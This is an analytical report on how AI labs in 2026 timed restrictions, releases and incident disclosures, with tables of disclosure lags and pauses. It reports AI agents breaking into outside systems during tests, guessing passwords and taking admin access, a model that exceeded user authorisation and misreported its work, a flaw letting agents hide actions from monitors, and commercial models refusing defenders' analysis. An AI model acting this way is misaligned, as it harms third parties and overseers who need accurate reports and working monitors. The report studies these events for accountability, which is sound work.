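Commey models the opposite risk, that withholding an AI model could help attackers. A spy agency or a rich criminal group that can't get a restricted model may steal it, copy its behaviour, buy access through someone else or use a foreign equivalent, while a hospital's two-person security team can do none of these things. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding the model lengthens the time that only attackers have the capability.

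The model allows for a head start like Glasswing's, but it protects people only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish the work, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey uses 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ as illustrations, so that defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. On these figures, the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would give a 33% chance of success, and 168 days would give 58%. If attackers needed only three months to find a substitute, the chance for 63 days would fall to 26%, and even an endless head start would succeed only 38% of the time.

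The calculation is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before 7 April, and Fable's guardrails kept much of the hacking ability from the public after 9 June. If the guardrails held, the head start continued after that date.

Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best downloadable models did as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, a comparable model would have become available to download between August and November 2026. A criminal could have had similar capabilities sooner with stolen access, or later if they lacked computers able to run the downloadable model.

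Restriction can also hurt defenders directly. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July, the commercial models it tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands. It finished the investigation by running GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and one incident can't show how common such refusals are. But Fable 5 similarly limited security staff outside Glasswing by passing many of their questions to a weaker model. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets qualified security professionals apply for its strongest models with fewer blocks.

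The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. With Commey's own starting figures, giving defenders a long head start narrowly beats immediately releasing a downloadable model with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. Commey acknowledges that these shares depend heavily on which combinations he chose to include. He also compares restriction with downloadable models, which a lab can't recall, but Anthropic kept Fable 5 on its own or its cloud partners' servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

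Whether Glasswing helped therefore depends largely on how soon serious attackers could have obtained something as good. Without data on real attackers, *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes they stay a generation behind until the public release, and Commey assumes they find a substitute within about a year on average.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

The models differ more sharply in how withholding an AI model affects a lab's business. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, each week of delay is a pure loss to the lab, so Landolt and colleagues worry that a lab would release an AI model too soon. Commey points out that restricted access also protects a lab's subscription revenue, makes its customers more dependent on it and gives it usage data. The lab gets these benefits whether or not the restriction protects anyone, so it might restrict an AI model for longer than the public interest requires.

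In October 2026 Amodei said on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He was speaking shortly before Anthropic's IPO, after months of accusations that its caution was a pose, so he had strong reasons to emphasize what the company had given up.

He also seems to have measured the delay from too early a date. In February, staff had only an early version, which Anthropic would have had to test before selling anyway. If Mythos Preview was ready for sale when Anthropic announced it, caution delayed the public release by nine weeks, not fifteen. At the rate the leading labs were releasing models, a competitor could still have launched two in that time.

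How much revenue Anthropic lost is unknown. Mythos was priced at five times the usual rate, so it was probably expensive to run, and a lab with a limited supply of chips can use them to serve customers of its other models. Some customers who would have bought Mythos in April presumably bought Opus instead. The $100 million in credits would have cost Anthropic less than their face value to provide, and even the full amount is about 0.01% of its valuation in May.

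Against this, Anthropic got weeks of publicity for its model's abilities, a working relationship with some 200 institutions and a subject to discuss with the US government. It then released a product that people already believed to be extraordinary. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, while it was keeping its best model from the public. The increase makes it hard to believe that the delay hurt the company badly, but it doesn't show that withholding the model was profitable, because investors had other reasons to pay more, chiefly the company's fast-growing sales.

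Anthropic probably gave up sales and some of its lead in the spring by withholding Mythos Preview, but it gained attention and customers that may have been worth more. The outside tests make it likely that the model's hacking ability was a real reason for the decision. The nine-week wait is also some evidence of sincerity, because a lab interested only in publicity could have announced the danger and started selling a week or two later. But a company that expected the publicity to make up for the lost sales would also have been willing to wait, so the delay is weaker evidence than Amodei's account of its cost implies.

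## How long the labs took to disclose incidents

Incidents are a better test of strategic timing than research or releases, because a lab doesn't choose when its model breaks into somebody else's computers. Anthropic, for example, did choose when to announce Claude Mythos Preview and when to sell it. Anyone who knows when a lab found out about an incident can count the days until it told the public.

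Seven incidents from September 2025 to September 2026 have dates firm enough to compare. In the first, spies used Claude against about 30 organizations. In the other six, a lab's own model got into outside computers during training or testing. Four of these involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that runs hacking tests for the labs. Its tests had an internet connection that should have been off.

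| Incident | Event | Lab learned of it | Lab told victims or authorities | Public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Australia's government, after OpenAI told it |
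| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Claude's three breaches | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's breach in an Irregular test | Unclear | Probably late July | Unclear | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta's breach | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | 5 August | The Information, the same day |
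| Google's three breaches | May 2026 | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

The late July dates come from Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant labs in late July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic found the fault, which Irregular had not known about, and told Irregular on 27 July. The other labs therefore probably heard between 27 and 31 July. Three of the lags below depend on that inference.

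| Incident | From event to discovery | Disclosure lag | Release inside the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Unclear | About 59 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | About 43 days | GPT-6 Astra |
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | 1 day | None |
| Claude's three breaches | About three months for the earliest | 6 days | Probably Claude Opus 5 |
| OpenAI in an Irregular test | Unclear | Probably 4–8 days | None known |
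| Meta | Unclear | Probably 5–9 days | None known |
| Google | Two to three months | Probably 49–53 days | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

All three of the long lags contain a model release, but that is weak evidence of a motive because releases were frequent. OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models every four to six weeks in mid-2026. At that pace, any 43-day period contains at least one release, while a six-day period contains one 14% to 21% of the time. No funding round is known to have closed during any of the lags. A better test of motive is whether each company's explanation fits its other actions.

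### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while looking for the answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, while it was still working out whether the attacker had reached customers' data. The company blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. It had also reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

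OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July and attributes the gap to late discovery. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led its staff to some Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is accurate when counting from the start of the attack, but by OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

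Hugging Face took part in that comparison, so OpenAI could hardly have invented the date. OpenAI also had little choice about disclosing the incident, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have identified OpenAI as responsible soon.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system, and two days later the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, so OpenAI was not hiding it. But disclosure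 lag is measured from when a lab notices an incident, so a lab that monitors its models badly can still have a very short lag.

The details took much longer. Executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face published a full reconstruction on 27 July. The next day OpenAI added brief notes to its original post, which Forlini (2026) compared unfavourably with Hugging Face's report in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. OpenAI said it had to finish a review with outside advisers first. That is believable, since two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own on the same day.

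OpenAI published the report eight days before it released GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. In the report, OpenAI disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, with different late-stage training, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A company that wanted to keep bad news away from its launch would have waited another fortnight to disclose this. OpenAI may have preferred to deal with awkward questions before the launch. That would also be a commercial motive, but it would have led to more disclosure.

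### One testing error at four labs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July and had found three breaches by the next day. It contacted the three victims on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July. A weekend and the three days' notice given to the victims account for most of the six days between finding the breaches and publishing.

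The earliest breach dated from April, and Anthropic missed it for about three months. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the tests could reach the internet, and admits that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Once Anthropic looked, it found everything within two days, so it seems to have missed the breach through inattention, and there is no sign that it knew earlier.

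Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a lab promptly reporting an embarrassing failure that nobody else knew about. Two of the victims had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not managed to reach the third. In the most serious breach, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's live database and carried on after recognizing that the company was real. The news also came in a bad week for Anthropic, which appears to have launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, published scores for the model with that date.

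Anthropic also had selfish reasons to disclose quickly. Irregular worked for several labs, so the story could easily have leaked, and a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose such incidents before the sale. Anthropic also uses the post to compare itself favorably with OpenAI. It stresses that OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw, whereas Claude used an open connection, and that the newest of its three models stopped when it identified its target as real. However, it warns readers not to conclude much from three cases.

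On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta admitted a similar breach on 5 August. The Information, a technology news site, had reported the Meta breach earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular, was still investigating, and would publish a full retrospective. This reasonably explains a delay of five to nine days, about as long as Anthropic's, though it is impossible to tell whether Meta would have spoken that week without the news report. Meta's statement did not name the model, which The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* describes that model as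 recently released, so Meta had a new product to protect when it made the statement.

Google heard from Irregular at about the same time and said nothing publicly for seven weeks. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google disclosed the breaches only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google argued that it had no need to disclose them, because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it detected that a system was real. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws. Google told the three victims and the federal authorities, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, but it is unclear when.

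Google defended a decision not to publish at all, while the other labs explained a delay. Its defence is weak because a company with a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not invited Gemini, which in one case guessed passwords until it got in. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and "doing actual cyberattacks". Anthropic had also published a case in which its model stopped by itself, so it did not treat a model's stopping as a reason to withhold an incident.

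If Google was timing the news to limit publicity, it failed. By 5 August three rivals had admitted to breaches in Irregular's tests, and a fourth admission that week would have attracted little attention. Because Google waited, its breach made headlines separately, 16 days after it released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its silence makes more sense if it was betting that the public would never find out.

Political considerations may also have affected when Google disclosed the breaches. The Straits Times reports that in the first week of August the White House invited Google and other labs to discuss voluntary security tests for AI models. But if Google had already told the federal authorities about the breaches by then, it was not hiding them from the officials who mattered most.

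### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

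Late discovery is a fair explanation for the eight weeks before 12 August. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and by the end of September it was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. As with Hugging Face, better monitoring in June would have made the review unnecessary.

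OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, admitted to a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected "much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts.

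In July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack after one day, without waiting for all the facts, and called the findings preliminary. Hugging Face had gone public even earlier, while it was still assessing the damage. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks Hugging Face's first notice expressed the right degree of certainty. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets, but those corrections were to the detailed account of 27 July.

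The Medicare breach was also simple, and Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". Services Australia began validating OpenAI's report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The flaw had therefore stayed open for a month after OpenAI recorded it, and any criminal could have found it in that time.

Kwon's second explanation to the committee, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This may explain why they wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, but it doesn't explain the month's delay. When OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's software, it told that company the next day.

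OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during that month, on 3 September, and wrote to Services Australia a week later. A critic could reasonably suspect that it wanted to launch the model before disclosing the incident. METR and Redwood's August report could not have revealed the Medicare incident before the launch, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That was a natural limit for a study of one attack, but OpenAI had known about the Medicare incident for two weeks when the report came out.

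Still, a launch at some point in those 29 days was likely anyway, and no public evidence connects it to the email. A backlog might also explain part of the delay, since OpenAI told the committee that it had notified more than 100 organizations of such incidents. But a national health insurer should have been among the first notified, and Kwon does not seem to have given a backlog as his reason.

The Australian government caused most of the delay in the last two weeks before the public learned of the breach. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and some government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced it himself. The news had reached Britain by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's public apology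 followed within days, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't written. This is evidence against concealment, since a lab determined to hide the breach could have kept quiet. OpenAI has also become faster at disclosing incidents. About a week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

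### Spies using Claude

Anthropic took longest to disclose an incident in which outsiders misused Claude. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, about 59 days after detecting suspicious activity. The company says a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. In the full report, Anthropic says it banned accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation. The victims therefore heard fairly quickly, but the investigation took only about a sixth of the time before publication. The authorities may have wanted a delay, and a detailed report takes some weeks to write.

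This disclosure looks more like promotion than any of the others. It made Claude look powerful enough to be useful to a state's spies and Anthropic look alert enough to catch them. It also supported the company's recent argument that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion that week (Fortune, 2025). Five days after the report, it announced investments from Microsoft and Nvidia, and six days after that it released Claude Opus 4.5.

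But Anthropic did not publish the report with the launch of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, although the investigation should have ended almost three weeks earlier. The report would also have told the investors little, because they would have learned about a serious misuse of Claude from Anthropic before they signed, if they were at all careful.

### The deadlines that did not apply

No AI law seems to have set any of these dates. The espionage campaign came before California's law took effect. An official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for the 15-day report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either. But LawAI, which studies AI law, calls it "far from clear"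 whether the Hugging Face attack fell under the reporting rules of California, New York or Illinois, though New York's law was not yet in force.

The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach may have applied to some of the incidents, but those reports aren't made public. Australia had no compulsory reporting scheme for such incidents. Its government is considering one, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a scheme.

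If California's 15-day deadline had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks. Anthropic would easily have met the deadline for Claude's three breaches, as would OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack.

### Voluntary and forced disclosures

Anthropic disclosed both of its cases before any outsider had reported them, and OpenAI did the same with its breach in Irregular's test. A newspaper forced Google to disclose its case, and reporting by The Information at least sped up Meta's disclosure. OpenAI's other two cases are mixed. It named itself as the Hugging Face attacker when it was likely to be caught, and it told Australia about the Medicare incident without being asked but left the public announcement to the government.

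The voluntary disclosures took about 59 days, 6 days and probably 4 to 8 days. Meta took 5 to 9 days and Google about 50, so the voluntary disclosures were not reliably faster. OpenAI made the fastest disclosure, after one day, but its victim had already gone to law enforcement. The voluntary disclosures of 2026 were partly a result of that case, because Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and that search exposed the fault in Irregular's tests.

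Voluntary and forced disclosures differed more in what they contained than in how long they took. Anthropic dated each step of its response and described each breach. Meta and Google issued short statements, and neither said which version of its model was responsible. It isn't clear when Meta's breach happened, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

OpenAI took a day to announce the Hugging Face attack, which it said involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", while the public waited six weeks to hear of the crude break-in at Medicare. This appears to fit the suspicion that labs publish impressive dangers early and embarrassing failures late, but the Hugging Face attack was already public, so OpenAI could choose only whether to admit responsibility. Anthropic showed the reverse pattern, taking two months to disclose the spies it had caught and six days to disclose its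 own failures. Google's silence is consistent with concealment, and it had nothing impressive to promote, since Gemini used basic techniques.

These comparisons leave out incidents that labs know about but have not made public. Only three of OpenAI's incidents appear in the table, although it has notified more than 100 organizations. A News reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour. Google's breaches would probably still be missing if a newspaper hadn't asked about them. An average of the lags in the table would therefore be too short, and only the labs could work out by how much.

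## OpenAI's paused and cancelled releases, August and September 2026

Disclosing an incident embarrasses a lab, while stopping work delays its products and may reduce its sales. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, withheld GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most customers, and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In April, Altman had called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", so OpenAI's conduct also tests that accusation.

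### GPT-6 Astra

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before the announcement. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI gave the news to a reporter first.

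This announcement fits the promotion explanation closely, because it concerned a danger that makes a model look capable and came 27 days before the model's release began. The speed is also suspicious, since OpenAI published this danger within about a day but took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach to Australia. Two cases don't establish a habit, though, and OpenAI had a practical reason to speak early. It planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra, and they could easily have leaked the news.

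On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned run was still on hold. The same day TIME published Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause, which followed the Hugging Face attack, was already over, so the headline was accurate only about the work still on hold. A lab that paused for publicity would more likely have announced the pause when it began.

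OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the version about to go on sale. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

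OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations on 3 September and promised paying customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The released version refuses to write exploits. Whatever the reason for the delay, Altman used it to sell the model, saying that safety work had taken extra time but that customers would find Astra "worth the wait", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

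### Altman's charge against Anthropic

A real change in capability is a good explanation for OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. It first published the framework in December 2023, long before it had a model like Astra to sell. The test results are OpenAI's own, but it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check them.

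This explanation doesn't help Altman much, because Mythos Preview was already finding unknown flaws in well-defended software in April. If that ability justified a restriction at OpenAI in September, it also gave Anthropic a reason for one in the spring.

OpenAI may also have copied Anthropic when it gave selected organizations early access, offered the public a version with safeguards, and reserved the most dangerous abilities for vetted testers. But this resembles Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more than the April announcement Altman attacked, because OpenAI never announced Astra as a finished product and then kept it from the public for two months. If OpenAI had been inflating its ratings to match the publicity around Mythos, it could have started with GPT-5.6 Sol.

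A critic can still say that both companies were marketing fear, since OpenAI's adoption of a practice doesn't show that Anthropic had no commercial motive for it. Altman can't easily make that argument now that he has defended a similar restriction as necessary.

### The two companies before their IPOs

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and in August they seemed to exchange roles. On 14 August, Anthropic argued that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI disclosed a pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip".

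At the start of September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic promoted new versions of Fable and Mythos that would interrupt less. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic was then close to publishing its IPO prospectus, and OpenAI was earlier in the process.

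Perhaps labs sound more commercial as their IPOs approach, rather than using alarm to sell shares. But OpenAI had a simpler reason to sound cautious, because its agents had just broken into another company. Anthropic was also responding to customers who had complained about refusals. The contrast between the two labs ended less than two weeks later, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

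On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI no longer planned to list in 2026 because events in safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". The Economist, in an article the Hindustan Times reprinted, called the remark a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic. The postponement may not have been a large sacrifice, since OpenAI had previously indicated that it was unlikely to be ready until the following year. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was aiming for a 2027 listing. Altman said that month that he was "0%" excited about running a public company.

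OpenAI may have had something to postpone, since it had filed its paperwork by September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also says the company pushed back its plans. But the delay probably did OpenAI little harm, and Altman's explanation for it could only make investors more nervous about Anthropic's shares. The delay is therefore weak evidence that safety concerns changed the date.

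### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. Eight days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

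OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved the release because the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized and did not always tell them accurately what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

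The Journal broke the story the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The date was awkward for a company that wanted attention for its products, though OpenAI may have preferred to answer questions about the missing model before the conference began. It is unclear whether OpenAI approached the newspaper or the newspaper found out first.

The second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had told the public about the pause within about a week, but it seems to have waited until 23 October to announce the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, people could reasonably have thought that the pause was still in effect. One reason for waiting is that OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and the agents had found flaws in other people's software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security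 overhaul* (2026) describes one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI had to let the maintainers repair such flaws before describing them, but it could have announced the restart without the details.

It is hard to judge whether 11 days were enough. OpenAI had blocked its models' internet access and repaired the weaknesses its agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, the groups that investigated the July attack, announced that they had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting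 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### What the pauses cost

| Work | Held back | Resumed or replaced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July attack | Before 18 August | 2 weeks |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | By 18 August, perhaps from 20 July | 28 August | 10 to 39 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Parts of development and release | Release began on 3 September | "Several weeks", by OpenAI's account |
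| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | 17 to 47 days until the replacement |

The range for the largest run depends on when OpenAI paused it, which the company has not said. The range for GPT-6.1 Astra depends on when in October it would have been released.

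The pauses affected OpenAI's sales much less than its training. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, all during the second pause. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI lists 26 October as the release date for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Between 3 September and 17 November, the company released new models on five dates, an average of 19 days apart. In June it had been releasing them every four to six weeks.

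The August delay may have hurt OpenAI more. When Astra appeared, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. But the company had stopped only part of its work. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI is a private company, and no public figures show how much revenue the pauses cost. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Early talks in December 2025 valued the company at $830 billion, and in November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But other developments could easily have hidden any effect that a few weeks' lost sales had on the valuation.

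The new monitoring may end up costing OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, and unlike the pauses, it is ongoing. The company also says that tighter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it hasn't given a dollar figure.

### Why a cancelled product is stronger evidence than a warning

A lab loses sales when it cancels a product but almost nothing when it issues a warning. Suppose the publicity from acting on a danger is worth B to any lab, the action costs C, and a sincere lab also values preventing the harm at H. An insincere lab acts only if B is greater than C, while a sincere one acts if B + H is greater than C. The action therefore distinguishes a sincere lab from an insincere one only when C is between B and B + H.

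By this standard, the restriction on Astra is weak evidence about OpenAI's sincerity. Describing a model as too good at hacking for general release makes it look impressive, so B was large, and OpenAI could still sell the guarded version. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because a company gains few customers by announcing that its next model is more deceptive than the one they already have, and OpenAI gave up at least a few weeks of selling an upgrade.

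The inference fails if the product was weak, because then C is small. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. So it was better than its predecessor in at least one way customers would notice. But businesses want agents they can leave to work alone. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so a lab that cared only about sales might also have cancelled it.

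It also fails when an incident has forced the lab to act. After a scandal, a lab that holds back a risky model also avoids the damage of a second scandal, which matters as much to an insincere lab as to a sincere one. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and broken into the Medicare portal, and another model had reached the internet eight days before the company confirmed the cancellation. Releasing a more deceptive model in October would have been a serious commercial risk.

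OpenAI also had to keep its staff, and several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that the company was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping researchers is a commercial reason to slow down, but only because people inside the company take the danger seriously. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, also saw the August pause as a good sign.

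The cancellation is less convincing because OpenAI did not clearly hold the next model to the same standard. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* puts the model's price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

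According to the system card reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time, and the new model may have been much better at staying within its instructions. The Free Press Journal notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

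## Warnings and delays around Anthropic's IPO

OpenAI put off its stock market listing in September 2026, but Anthropic went ahead with its own. Between late May and November, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors and then $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. In the same months it published a report on self-improving AI and postponed training its next model, and Amodei twice called on the industry to slow down. If labs time their warnings for investors, the dates and wording of these publications should show it.

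| Date in 2026 | Money | Warnings and safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $65 billion funding round | | |
| 1 June | Notice of the confidential draft S-1 | | |
| 4 June | | Report on AI that builds AI | |
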